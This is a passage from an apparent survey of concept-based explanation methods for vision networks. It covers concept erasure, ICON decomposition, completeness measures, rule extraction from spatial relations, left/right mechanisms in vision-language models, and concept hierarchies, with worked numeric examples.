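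*Amnesic Probing* (2020) applied erasure to language models. If a model uses a property such as a word's part of speech, erasing that property should make its predictions worse. Here too, a probe's success did not show that the model used the property.

Subtracting one direction may remove too little, because other directions can carry the same information. *LEACE* (2023) gives formulas for removing all the information that a linear classifier could use while changing the activations as little as possible. The simplest version requires knowing whether each picture contains the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, it becomes

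```
a′ = a − (z − p) d
```

where z is 1 if the picture contains the concept and 0 otherwise, p is the share of pictures that contain it, and d is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. In the earlier example of computing a vector for stripes, these averages were (5, 2) and (2, 3), so d = (3, −1). Half of those pictures were striped, so the formula subtracts half of d from every striped picture and adds half to every plain one. Both groups now have the average (3.5, 2.5), and a linear classifier can do no better than guess the same probability for every picture. The main version of LEACE doesn't need labels for new pictures. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that subtracting a single direction is equivalent to it if the activations have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, which real activations rarely are.

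Even LEACE can leave a concept available to later layers, because nonlinear predictors may still recover it, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. For example, suppose striped pictures have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and plain ones have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing, but the product of the two activations is 1 for every striped picture and −1 for every plain one. Later layers are nonlinear and could compute something similar. An unchanged label after erasure therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept.

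Erasing one concept can also remove part of another. Suppose the direction for grass is (1, 0). The erasure reduces the grass in the zebra picture from 5 units to 1.8, because the grass direction is not at right angles to the erased one. Some of the fall in the zebra score may therefore come from the missing grass. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports that erasing one concept from image generators noticeably degraded others, particularly those correlated with it or not at right angles to it.

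One remedy is to hold the other concepts fixed. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, derive a formula for the smallest change that removes the chosen concepts and keeps the amounts of all other listed concepts the same. In the example, the activations must contain no stripes and 5 units of grass, which gives (5, 6.67). Removing stripes this way *raises* the zebra score to 16.67. In this invented network, moving along the stripe direction raises the zebra score only because it also adds grass. TCAV would not detect this, because its derivative for picture 1 is positive.

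Holding concepts fixed has its own drawbacks. It protects only the concepts on the list, and it required a larger change to the activations (6.67 instead of 4). A large change may produce activations that no real picture would cause, and the network's label for them may reveal little about how it classifies real pictures.

### Correlated concepts and ICON decomposition

Correlations in the test pictures can produce misleading results even when nothing is erased. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from marks that differed between hospitals, which also had different rates of pneumonia. If the hospitals' patients also differ in age, age will be correlated with the marks, and someone who tests for age alone may wrongly conclude that the network uses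 it.

We can calculate the size of this error in a simple case. Suppose a unit's activation depends only on a patient's sex, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.6 in the test data. Income alone then explains 0.6² = 36% of the activation's variance, although income has no influence on the activation. Adding income to a regression that already includes sex explains no more of the variance.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use this idea to examine many concepts together:

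1. Take pictures that were not used for training, label them with every concept on the list and with the correct outcome, and record a layer's activations.
2. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, and a weighted sum of the activations, that vary together as strongly as possible. Subtract what these sums account for and look for another pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, rank the concepts by the size of their weights. Credit each one only with the variance it explains beyond those ranked above it.
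4. Add up each concept's credits. The rest of the layer's variance is the unexplained share.

The first test of ICON used simulated pictures with 100 concepts, only 15 of which affected the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, ICON's errors in the two hidden layers tested were 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. For the final output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, linear probes gave the irrelevant ones 8 to 12 times as much importance, while the importance ICON gave them hardly changed.

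In another experiment, Rane and colleagues added a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in a skin data set and trained a VGG-16 on each version. As more of the pictures contained the lens, its share of the total credit in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then tested the network trained without the lens on several sets of pictures in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. These test pictures could not change what the network had learned, but the linear probe's share for the lens still rose to as much as 12%. ICON's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, though ICON found the lens in the early layers, where any visible object leaves traces.

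Rane and colleagues also examined brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they trained a network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, which supports ICON's attribution.

A second network predicted people's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to actual age and almost none to the other concepts, leaving 22% unexplained. Linear probes also ranked employment status, sex and income highly, but follow-up tests found no significant evidence that the predictions depended on these concepts beyond their relation to age.

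The ranking in step 3 makes false alarms rarer, but it could hide a concept that the network uses. If two correlated concepts both influence a layer, the one with the larger weight gets all the variance they share. The outcome is also ranked, so it could be assigned variance that is due to a shortcut that almost always accompanies it. ICON is also limited to linear relationships, so a large unexplained share of the variance can mean either that a concept is missing from the list or that the network represents one nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results with other tests because the method only observes the network without intervening.

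### Completeness

Ten concepts may each affect a label and still not be enough to predict it. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures how much a set of concepts leaves out. The method computes how strongly each concept appears in each part of a picture, then trains a small network to turn these numbers back into activations. The original network's later layers process the rebuilt activations as usual.

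```
completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − accuracy of guessing)
             / (accuracy of the network    − accuracy of guessing)
```

If the network is 90% accurate, guessing gives 10% and the concepts give 70%, completeness is 60/80 = 0.75.

With one yes-or-no concept and two labels, nothing needs to be trained. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for this case, which amounts to predicting the network's more common label for inputs with the concept and its more common label for inputs without it. Suppose 40% of the pictures contain wheels, and the network labels 90% of these and 20% of the others "vehicle". Predicting "vehicle" for pictures with wheels and the other label for the rest then matches the network on 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 80% = 84% of the pictures.

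Some concepts help predict a network's answer only in combination. Suppose a network answers "yes" if exactly one of the concepts A and B is present, and each is present in half of the pictures, independently of the other. Either concept alone predicts the answer no better than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0, but together they have a completeness of 1. TCAV can miss such concepts, because adding A raises the score for "yes" when B is absent and lowers it when B is present. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness of a set among its concepts with Shapley values, which average how much completeness each concept adds over all possible orders of adding them. Here, whichever concept comes second adds 1, so A and B get 0.5 each.

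High completeness does not show that the network uses the concepts. If every wolf in the data stands in snow and no husky does, "snow" is complete for these two labels, even if the network classifies the animals only by their muzzles. This is possible because the small network can learn to turn "snow" into activations typical of wolves. Yeh and colleagues also measure accuracy against the correct labels, so a set of concepts can score well without reproducing the network's mistakes.

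Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compare the concepts with the network's actual outputs instead. Their framework covers methods that turn activations into concepts and then rebuild the activations from them, such as CRAFT and sparse autoencoders. They prove that

```
smallest output error achievable from the concepts
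    ≤ output error with the rebuilt activations
    ≤ L × error in the rebuilt activations
```

All three errors are root mean squares over the pictures. L limits how much the later layers can amplify a change in the activations. For instance, if a score is 3a₁ + 4a₂, L is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so an error of 0.2 in the activations can cause an error of at most 1 in the score. Methods that minimise the rebuilding error therefore also limit how incomplete their concepts can be.

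Kůr and colleagues tested these limits on a ResNet-50 with five ways of finding concepts. The output error was about a quarter of the limit just before the final layer and about a tenth of the limit slightly earlier in the network. One reason is that most rebuilding errors lay in directions that hardly affected the output.

They also studied when the contributions of single concepts add up to the score. If the score is a linear function of the concepts, the contributions add up exactly to the score from the rebuilt activations. This holds whether one measures them by adding concepts one at a time to an empty picture, removing them from the full one, or multiplying each by its gradient. For a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed limit on the error was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error or more, so it was of little practical use.

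The guarantees do not ensure that the concepts mean anything to people. If a researcher declares each unit to be a concept, rebuilding is perfect and all the errors are zero, but nobody understands the network any better.

### Smallest sets that keep or change a label

Canizales and colleagues use erasure to define two kinds of explanation, each a set of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a set that is enough to keep the network's label, no matter which other concepts one erases. A *contrastive* explanation is a set whose erasure changes the label. Each set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it meets the same definition.

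Suppose a network labels a picture "ship", and the listed concepts are hull, mast and water. A researcher erases every combination of them and records the label each time.

| Concepts kept | Label |
|---|---|
| hull, mast, water | ship |
| hull, water | ship |
| mast, water | ship |
| hull, mast | truck |
| hull | truck |
| mast | truck |
| water | truck |
| none | truck |

The abductive explanations are {hull, water} and {mast, water}. Each is a condition that is sufficient for the label, so together they already form a set of propositional rules:

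```
ship ← hull ∧ water
ship ← mast ∧ water
```

The contrastive explanations are {water} and {hull, mast}. To keep the label, at least one concept from each must remain, which gives water ∧ (hull ∨ mast). This condition is equivalent to the two rules.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to tabulate. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the label away from the original one. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by erasing all the others and running the later layers once. The assumption would fail if, for example, a mast without water counted against "ship", but they report some evidence that it holds in their networks.

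They defined the concepts with text prompts for CLIP and translated each network's activations into CLIP's space and back. They tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite pictures. Because each picture can have hundreds or thousands of explanations, they counted how often each one recurred among pictures with the same correct label or the same mistake. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered a whole group, meaning that at least one of them applied to each picture. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more pictures than longer ones.

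Some of the explanations make sense, such as "harbour" for a ship and "forest" for a deer, though both refer to the surroundings. Others are strange. One of the most common explanations for "ship" was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}, and "fairy" was among the most common for farmland. The strange explanations may mean that the network relies on irrelevant features, but they could also come from poor concept vectors or from errors in translating to CLIP's space and back. Canizales and colleagues suspect that the translation may explain why VGG19 had the least plausible explanations. One of their erasure methods often changed VGG19's label even when it erased nothing, so they did not use that method on VGG19.

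The choice of erasure method also affects the rules. If erasing "water" also weakens "hull", a researcher may conclude that "water" is necessary when the network actually depends on "hull". Like the formulas for single units, the rules for "ship" don't specify where the concepts appear.

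## Computing spatial relations between concepts

Concept masks, such as those from Net2Vec, can supply the positions that the rules for "ship" lack. Rabold and colleagues got the facts behind their face rule by applying simple geometry to such masks, without examining the network any further at this step.

### From masks to facts

For each picture, a program converts the masks into facts as follows:

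1. Divide each concept's mask into connected regions. Keep the largest and discard the others as noise.
2. Draw the smallest upright rectangle around the region. Its centre is the position of the part.
3. Compare the positions of every two parts and write down each relation that holds.

Part A is top_of part B if A is higher and the horizontal offset is at most twice the vertical offset. The other directions work the same way. Image rows are usually numbered from the top, so a smaller y means higher.

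```
Δx = x of A − x of B
Δy = y of A − y of B

top_of(A, B)   if Δy < 0 and |Δx| ≤ 2|Δy|
left_of(A, B)  if Δx < 0 and |Δy| ≤ 2|Δx|
```

Suppose a face has an eye at (85, 80), a nose at (112, 110) and a mouth at (112, 150).

| A and B | Δx | Δy | top_of(A, B) | left_of(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye, nose | −27 | −30 | yes, 27 ≤ 60 | yes, 30 ≤ 54 |
| eye, mouth | −27 | −70 | yes, 27 ≤ 140 | no, 70 > 54 |
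| nose, mouth | 0 | −40 | yes, 0 ≤ 80 | no, same column |

Each relation covers directions up to 63° on either side of its axis, so neighbouring relations overlap. That is why the eye is both above the nose and to the left of it. The program writes these facts:

```
contains(face1, p1).   isa(p1, eye).
contains(face1, p2).   isa(p2, nose).
contains(face1, p3).   isa(p3, mouth).
top_of(p1, p2).        left_of(p1, p2).
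top_of(p1, p3).        top_of(p2, p3).
```

It leaves out right_of and bottom_of, which are left_of and top_of with the parts swapped. The rule learner treats every fact not on the list as false, so if the detector misses the nose, the learner treats the picture as having no nose.

Keeping only the largest region works for noses and mouths but would lose an eye, so Rabold and colleagues kept the two largest regions for eyes. This requires knowing in advance how many eyes there are. If the detector misses an eye, the program treats a patch of noise as the second one. If both eyes merge into one region, its centre lies between them, and the program finds an eye directly above the nose.

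The rectangle's centre is also sensitive to stray pixels. Suppose the eye's mask runs from x = 75 to x = 95, and a thin false strip extends it to x = 125. The centre moves from 85 to 100, and the eye is no longer left_of the nose, because 30 > 24. The average position of all the pixels in the region would hardly move.

Coarse activation maps cause similar errors. In the last map of VGG-16, each position corresponds to 16 × 16 pixels. If the eye and nose each activate only the position that contains their centre, the offset between them changes from (−27, −30) to (−32, −16), and the eye barely qualifies as top_of the nose.

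Rough masks can be good enough for computing spatial relations when the parts are far apart. The nose masks from AlexNet had an IoU of only 0.23 with the target masks, yet the rules for AlexNet matched the network's output on 99% of the test pictures.

### Richer vocabularies

CoReX, a system by Finzel and colleagues, gives the rule learner more kinds of relation. Its simplest directional relations compare average positions and don't limit the sideways offset, so the eye is left_of the mouth as well as above it. If the mouth were one pixel further right, the nose would also be left_of the mouth, although people wouldn't describe a face that way.

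CoReX also has eight-way orientation, which adds diagonals such as "top left". With eight equal sectors of 45°, the eye is at the top left of the nose and at the top middle of the mouth. The second result is close to a border, since the eye is 21° from the vertical and the sector ends at 22.5°. More directions make the facts more precise, but also put more pairs of parts near a border.

Topological relations describe how two regions meet, regardless of direction. The nine-intersection model divides the picture into the interior, boundary and exterior of region A, does the same for region B, and checks which of the nine combinations share any points. Four simple questions are enough to separate the most common relations:

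| Relation | Do the interiors meet? | Do the boundaries meet? | Is part of A outside B? | Is part of B outside A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is disjoint from B | no | no | yes | yes |
| A touches B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A overlaps B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A contains B | yes | possibly | yes | no |

These relations can express that a pupil is inside an eye, which directions cannot, but they need accurate outlines. Two masks that should touch usually have a small gap or overlap, so "touches" is rarely true. Masks from late layers tend to be too large, which makes the masks of neighbouring parts overlap.

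Distance classes describe whether two regions are close. In CoReX, close_to(A, B) holds if the distance between A and B is below a fixed limit. The same eyes may be 54 pixels apart in a portrait and 5 in a group photograph, so a limit in pixels mostly measures face size. Dividing the distance by the width of the face would fix this. CoReX can also represent that a part lies horizontally or vertically between two others, such as a nose between the eyes.

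All these relations either hold or don't, so moving a part by one pixel can change a fact. A fuzzy relation instead holds to a degree between 0 and 1. One simple definition for a part A that is higher than B and to its left is

```
degree of top_of(A, B)  = Δy² / (Δx² + Δy²)
degree of left_of(A, B) = Δx² / (Δx² + Δy²)
```

The eye is then top_of the nose to degree 0.55 and left_of it to degree 0.45. For the mouth, the degrees are 0.87 and 0.13. Small shifts in position now change the degrees only slightly, but an ordinary rule learner accepts only true or false, so the degrees need either a threshold or a learner that can handle them. The eye is certainly higher than the nose, and 0.55 describes only the direction, not a probability.

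Some relations have no obvious formula. For example, a person riding a horse and a person standing behind one may have similar positions in the picture. Rabold and colleagues suggest learning such relations from examples, as Logic Tensor Networks do. A model trained on labelled pairs of parts learns to predict a label such as "riding" from the network's output for each pair. It needs many labelled pairs and may use the wrong information. If most pictures of people with horses show riders, it could learn to predict "riding" whenever both concepts are present.

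### Mirrored pictures, rotation and depth

Mirroring a picture swaps left_of and right_of but leaves top_of, "between", distances and topological relations unchanged. This matters for teapots, which can face either way. Of CoReX's rules for the 161 pictures that a VGG-16 had labelled as teapots, the one that covered the most pictures (97) used "above". The next two used "middle right" (89 pictures) and "right of" (52).

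Rotating a picture by a quarter turn can change top_of into left_of, so directions make sense only if the pictures have a standard orientation or the program measures directions from the object's own axis, such as the line between the eyes. Slides of colon tissue have no natural top, yet one CoReX rule for cancerous tissue, which covered 213 of 250 pictures, required one unnamed concept to be at the bottom right of another. That position can hardly be a sign of cancer, since someone could have put the slide under the microscope the other way round. The rule may instead reflect a constant offset between the maps of two filters.

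Masks also don't record depth. A cup that is top_of a plate in a photograph may be standing on the plate or behind it. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used depth questions from CV-Bench, a set of questions about pictures. When one of the two objects was clearly higher in the picture, it was also farther away in about 85% of cases. A top_of fact can therefore stand for "behind", and the rule learner can't detect this. Overlapping masks don't show that two objects touch, either, since a bird in front of the moon also overlaps it.

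### Structural concept graphs

A researcher can give the concepts' positions to a second network and let it learn how they matter, instead of choosing a vocabulary of relations. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did this with structural concept graphs in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*. They first found the most important concepts for each class with a version of ACE that used Grad-CAM to ignore the background. Without this filter, ACE had mostly returned scenery for the ambulance class, which had only 50 pictures.

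Every picture then gets one graph per class. Each node is one of the class's concepts and stores the activations of the best-matching patch, or a constant if no patch matches. An edge runs from every concept to every other. It stores the coordinates of both concepts and a number eⱼᵢ, the learned dependence of concept i on concept j for that class. In each layer, a graph network updates the features fᵢ of concept i with information from the others:

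```
new fᵢ = W₁fᵢ + Σⱼ W₃ [ eⱼᵢ W₂fⱼ , edgeⱼᵢ ]
```

Here edgeⱼᵢ starts as the coordinates, the square brackets join two lists of numbers, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned weights. After three such layers, another small network combines the graphs of all classes into scores. Training adjusts everything until these scores match those of the original classifier. Gradients then measure the positive or negative contribution of each concept and edge to a label.

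A positive edge between the wheels and the ladder of a fire engine means that their positions count in favour of the label, but edges do not describe the relation in words, such as "the ladder is above the wheels".

When Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the contributions of the graph edges between the wheels and the other parts fell. This is a reasonable check of the graph network, but because that network receives the coordinates as input, this drop cannot show that the original classifier relates the wheels to the ladder.

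A second test did use the original classifier, an Xception network. For 119 pictures that it had misclassified, Ge and colleagues replaced the concepts that the graph identified as causes of the error with better examples from other pictures of the correct class. The network then misclassified only 5 of the pictures, compared with 117 when they pasted in random patches and 115 when they replaced concepts that the graph rated as good. The graph was therefore very useful for finding the patches that caused errors. The test provides less evidence about relations, because the graph attributed only 6 of the 119 errors to structure alone and 108 to both structure and concepts.

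Their last experiment used photographs of toy vehicles. In the training pictures, all buses had one pose, all military vehicles a second and all tanks a third. A ResNet-18 trained on them was only 50% accurate on a set of pictures with mixed poses. For most of the errors, the graph showed good concepts and bad edges. Adding 450 pictures of military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy to 60%, while adding 450 in the old pose did not help. This fits the diagnosis, but a new pose also changes how each part looks, so the improvement may not have come from the relations.

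### Relations in the picture and in the network

A program that computes top_of(nose, mouth) from the positions of the nose and mouth will find it true of a normal face regardless of how the classifier works. The result therefore describes the picture and does not show that the network represents or uses the relation.

The three CNNs trained on the Picasso faces depend on arrangement, but each feature could appear only in a fixed set of places. A network could therefore check for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth near the bottom without comparing their positions. AlexNet and VGG-16 could do this easily, since their first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every unit at every position. Checking places and comparing positions give the same labels on these pictures. Moving the whole face would distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the position of every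 feature but not the relations between them.

CoReX has a related limitation. Finzel and colleagues could remove a concept from the network by setting its filters to zero, but they could remove a relation only from the rules. Removing a relation therefore doesn't show what the network does with positions, because that requires changing something inside the network.

### Left and right in a small CLIP-style model

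*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) uses a task small enough that the whole computation can be traced. The pictures are rows of ten pixels containing one or two objects. Each object is a single pixel whose number gives its kind. Captions have the form "17 is on the left of 19". As in CLIP, training brings the vectors of matching pictures and captions together.

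In a typical run, the model saw 20 kinds of object alone during training, but only 15 of them in pairs. The test used pairs of the remaining five, so the model could not have memorised the answers. With enough kinds of object in training, it chose the right caption for most of these new pairs. Showing each pair in more positions made little difference.

To find out how this works, Yamamoto and colleagues reduced the picture encoder to one layer with four attention heads. When the summary token collected information from the pixels, one head gave more weight to the object on the right, usually regardless of its kind, while the other three tended to give more weight to the object on the left.

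The reason lies in how a head computes its weights. Each token's vector is the sum of a part e for what it is and a part p for where it is. The score of pixel j for the summary token s therefore has four terms:

```
score = (eₛ + pₛ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)
      = eₛWeⱼ + eₛWpⱼ + pₛWeⱼ + pₛWpⱼ

attention weight of j is proportional to exp(score)
```

W is a table of learned weights. In the head that favoured the right, the second term rose steadily from left to right.

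Suppose that this term adds 0.5 per position and that object 19 always scores 1 higher than object 17. If the objects are at positions 3 and 7, the term gives the one on the right 2 more than the other. If that is object 19, it gets exp(3) ≈ 20 times as much weight as object 17. If it is object 17, it still gets exp(1) ≈ 2.7 times as much weight as object 19. But if the objects are next to each other, the term adds only 0.5 more for the one on the right, so object 19 gets more weight whichever side it is on. Moving both objects two places to the right changes none of these ratios. In this example, the head does compare two positions, but imperfectly.

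When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the second term from all the heads, accuracy on new pairs fell to about 50%. The model could still recognise which two objects were present, but not their order. Removing the position information from what the pixels pass to the summary token had the same effect, so the uneven attention is only part of the mechanism. A model for pictures of 4 × 4 pixels, which was 98% accurate on new pairs, had the same slope.

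This is good causal evidence that a network can learn a comparison that works for objects it has never seen together. However, each object was a single pixel, so the network did not have to recognise and locate real objects. We don't yet know whether large models learn the same mechanism from photographs.

### Position and order in larger models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder turns the picture into one vector per patch, and a language model processes these vectors together with the question.

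In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of a given square. They ran a model on two different pictures with different questions and copied the last word's vector from one run into the other.

In a Qwen2-VL model with 7 billion weights, copying from the other run had no effect in the first 20 layers. Copying in the next three layers made the model name the colour in its own picture at the position of the other run's answer. If that answer was the third square, for instance, the model named the colour of its own third square. Copying in later layers made it give the other run's colour. The model therefore works out which position it needs before it retrieves the colour.

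Linear probes could also decode an object's position from the vision encoder's output with almost perfect accuracy. Their predictions were consistent even for the background, in strips above and below each object. But the squares were always in the same three places, so "third from the left" and "near the right edge" always described the same square.

*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a later step, in which the models add a code for an object's location to the activations of words. Changing these codes changed the models' answers about location.

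### Mirroring only the position code

A vision transformer gives every patch a code for its row and column. In November 2026, Cui, Yang and colleagues tested how much this code contributes to answers about left and right. They mirrored the column numbers but not the pixels, so that in a picture W patches wide, a patch in column w was numbered W − 1 − w. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as it did when the picture itself was mirrored.

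The table shows how often this happened for 383 questions from CV-Bench, each with two possible answers. The first column of numbers gives the agreement before any change to the code.

| Model | Normal code | Mirrored code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6% | 90% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46% | 88% |

The smallest change was in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tends to answer "left" whatever the picture shows. A large effect is not surprising, because mirroring the code is almost the same as moving every patch to the opposite side. Less predictably, mirroring the code in only the last of the vision transformer's 32 blocks produced about three quarters of the effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

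The language model also numbers the patches it receives. Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored those numbers and counted only the answers that the model got right for both the normal and the mirrored picture. At most 2.8% of these answers changed. This is weak evidence for the Qwen2.5-VL models, since the edit barely changes their computation. The edit is much larger in InternVL3, and the answers still hardly changed.

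Because there are only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes an answer produces the opposite one. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore also scrambled the columns in other ways. Shifting the code by half the width of the picture changed 78–84% of the answers, almost as many as mirroring did. Random scrambling that reversed the order of the two objects changed 19–31 percentage points more answers than random scrambling that kept it. But scrambling that kept the order still changed 17–44% of the answers, depending on the model. The order of the objects in the code therefore matters, but part of the effect of mirroring comes from disrupting the code in general.

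Questions with four possible answers (left, right, on and under) give clearer evidence of direction. On these questions, mirroring the code changed 72–95% of the answers to the opposite side. When random scrambling changed an answer in the Qwen models, the new answer was the opposite side in 3–39% of cases. Choosing randomly among the three other answers would give the opposite side 33% of the time.

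These experiments establish that the models take left and right mainly from the vision encoder's position code, but not that the models compare two objects. Reversing the order of two objects often also moves the first one into the other half of the picture, and Cui, Yang and colleagues did not separate these effects. This leaves the same ambiguity as in the Picasso faces, because a model that answered "left" whenever the first object was in the left half could produce many of the same results.

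A model that represents left_of(A, B) also has to keep track of which object is A and which is B. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) studies how language models connect objects to these two roles. Cui, Yang and colleagues exchanged the two objects in each question, which should change the answer from "left" to "right" or from "above" to "below". Their three main models gave the same answer after the exchange on 64–93% of the questions they had answered wrongly. The models may have confused the roles, failed to find one of the objects, or ignored the second object.

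## Finding hierarchical relations between concepts

Hierarchical relations, such as a cat being an animal, hold in every picture, unlike spatial relations such as a nose being above a mouth. A rule learner can use hierarchical relations as background knowledge and then learn one rule about animals instead of separate rules about cats, dogs and horses.

### Is-a and part-of

The statement is_a(cat, animal) means that every cat is an animal, and part_of(wheel, car) means that wheels are components of cars. Both place a narrower concept under a broader one, but they allow different conclusions about a region p1 in a picture.

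| Inference | is_a(cat, animal) | part_of(wheel, car) |
|---|---|---|
| From narrow to broad | p1 is a cat, so p1 is an animal | p1 is a wheel, but p1 is not a car |
| From the absence of the broad concept | no animals, so no cats | no cars, but a wheel may still lie on the ground |
| Passing on properties | all animals here are asleep, so the cat is asleep | the car is red, but its wheels may be black |
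| Chains | a Siamese is a cat, so it is an animal | a tyre is part of a wheel, so it is part of a car |

Confusing the two can make a rule give wrong answers. Suppose a picture shows traffic if it contains two different cars:

```
traffic(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, car),
              contains(F, B), isa(B, car), A ≠ B.
```

If the background knowledge mistakenly contains is_a(wheel, car), every wheel counts as a car. A parked car with two visible wheels then counts as three cars, which triggers the rule for traffic.

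It is hard to tell from pixels alone whether one concept is a kind of another or a part of it. Every pixel that shows a cat also shows an animal, and every pixel that shows a car's wheel also shows a car. A method that only checks whether one concept's pixels lie within another's will therefore confuse the two relations.

### Connecting a network to an existing ontology

A researcher can take the hierarchy from an ontology and look for its concepts in the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, did this with artificial pictures of trains. They trained three CNNs, each to recognise one type of train with about 99% accuracy. They also wrote an ontology that defines the types through simpler concepts. Two of its statements, in words, are:

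```
has a reinforced car AND has a passenger car  →  war train
type A  =  war train OR empty train
```

The networks' training labels gave only the type of train, not the ontology's other concepts. For each of the other concepts, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained a *mapping network*, a small probe on activations from the main network's last layers. Some mapping networks were a single unit and others had three small layers.

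Suppose the mapping networks detect a reinforced car and a passenger car. A reasoning program then derives "war train" from the first statement and "type A" from the second. If the main network also answered "type A", these two observations and two statements form a justification of its answer. The program looks for justifications that contain no unnecessary statements.

This ontology also includes the earlier rule about long freight trains. The rule could still fail on a picture with two trains, because the mapping networks give only one answer per picture.

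De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite expected a network to encode the concepts relevant to its task. They call a concept relevant to a type of train if, in some situations, learning that the concept applies is enough to establish that the train is of that type. They tested 11 concepts on all three networks, training each mapping network on 800 pictures. Relevant concepts were usually the easiest to find. They could not find "has an open-roof car", which is relevant to none of the three types, in any of the networks.

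This comparison is more informative than the accuracy of a single probe, because the same concept was easier or harder to find depending on the main network's task. An exception was "long train", which was easy to find in the network for type C even though it is irrelevant there, because most type C trains in the data happened to be long.

The mapping networks also needed little data. They were usually more accurate than CNNs trained to recognise the same concepts directly from the pictures, especially with few labelled examples.

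The weak point is the step from "war train" to "type A", which the reasoning program performs. The main network may never compute "war train" when producing its answer. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compare this to describing a geometric phenomenon in Cartesian or polar coordinates: both descriptions are meaningful, even if neither matches how a person understands the phenomenon internally. This is a fair defence of the justifications as descriptions of the trains, but the kind of intervention used to test single concepts would be needed to support them as descriptions of the network.

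Concept Induction also takes its hierarchy from outside, and Dalal and colleagues mention a study that used one derived from Wikipedia.

Researchers can also build a hierarchy into a new classifier. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* starts with a classifier trained on broad concepts such as "contains vegetables", then uses sparse autoencoders to find narrower ones such as "contains onions" in that classifier's vectors. A second classifier, HiCEM, learns both levels. If a user corrects HiCEM by marking onions as present, it also marks vegetables as present. In a study, 20 participants judged whether discovered concepts were related to their parent concepts. In 68% of their answers, they accepted the discovered concept as an example of its parent or as the same thing, compared with 4% for random words.

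*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces Deep-HiCEM, which adds a further level of concepts, such as "red apple" under "apple". Its accuracy on the main task stayed within about one percentage point of HiCEM's. These hierarchies are part of the new classifiers, so they do not describe classifiers that were already trained.

### Extracting a tree from class vectors

To find the hierarchy in an existing network, a program has to infer which concepts are related and which of them is broader. The similarity between two concept vectors can show that "cat" and "animal" are related, but not which is broader, because it is the same in both directions. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) mentions regions as an alternative to single vectors, because one region can lie inside another.

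Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, keep single vectors but get the direction from the way they build the tree. They studied CLIP and similar models in four steps:

1. For each class, average the vectors of its training pictures, of texts that describe it, or of both. The average is called the class's centroid.
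2. Join the two most similar classes into a group. Keep joining the most similar classes or groups until only one group remains. Each join creates a parent, whose vector is the average of its two children's vectors, scaled to length 1.
3. Name each parent after the WordNet entry whose description has the closest vector, without using any name twice.
4. Compare the tree with three general ontologies, called SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago.

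Step 2 is called agglomerative clustering. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between cat and dog, 0.3 between cat and truck, and 0.2 between dog and truck. The program joins cat and dog first, then adds truck, which has an average similarity of 0.25 to the pair.

The procedure always returns a complete tree, so ten classes produce nine parent nodes even if the model represents only three meaningful groups. One tree for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, grouped birds and deer under "avifaunal", which means "relating to bird life".

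Schwalbe and colleagues tested how well such trees match the models' behaviour by using the trees to classify pictures. The usual method picks the class whose vector is closest to the picture's. The tree method starts at the top and keeps moving to the closer of two children until it reaches a class. They used the ratio of the two accuracies to measure faithfulness. The table gives averages over 13 models and three ways of computing the class vectors.

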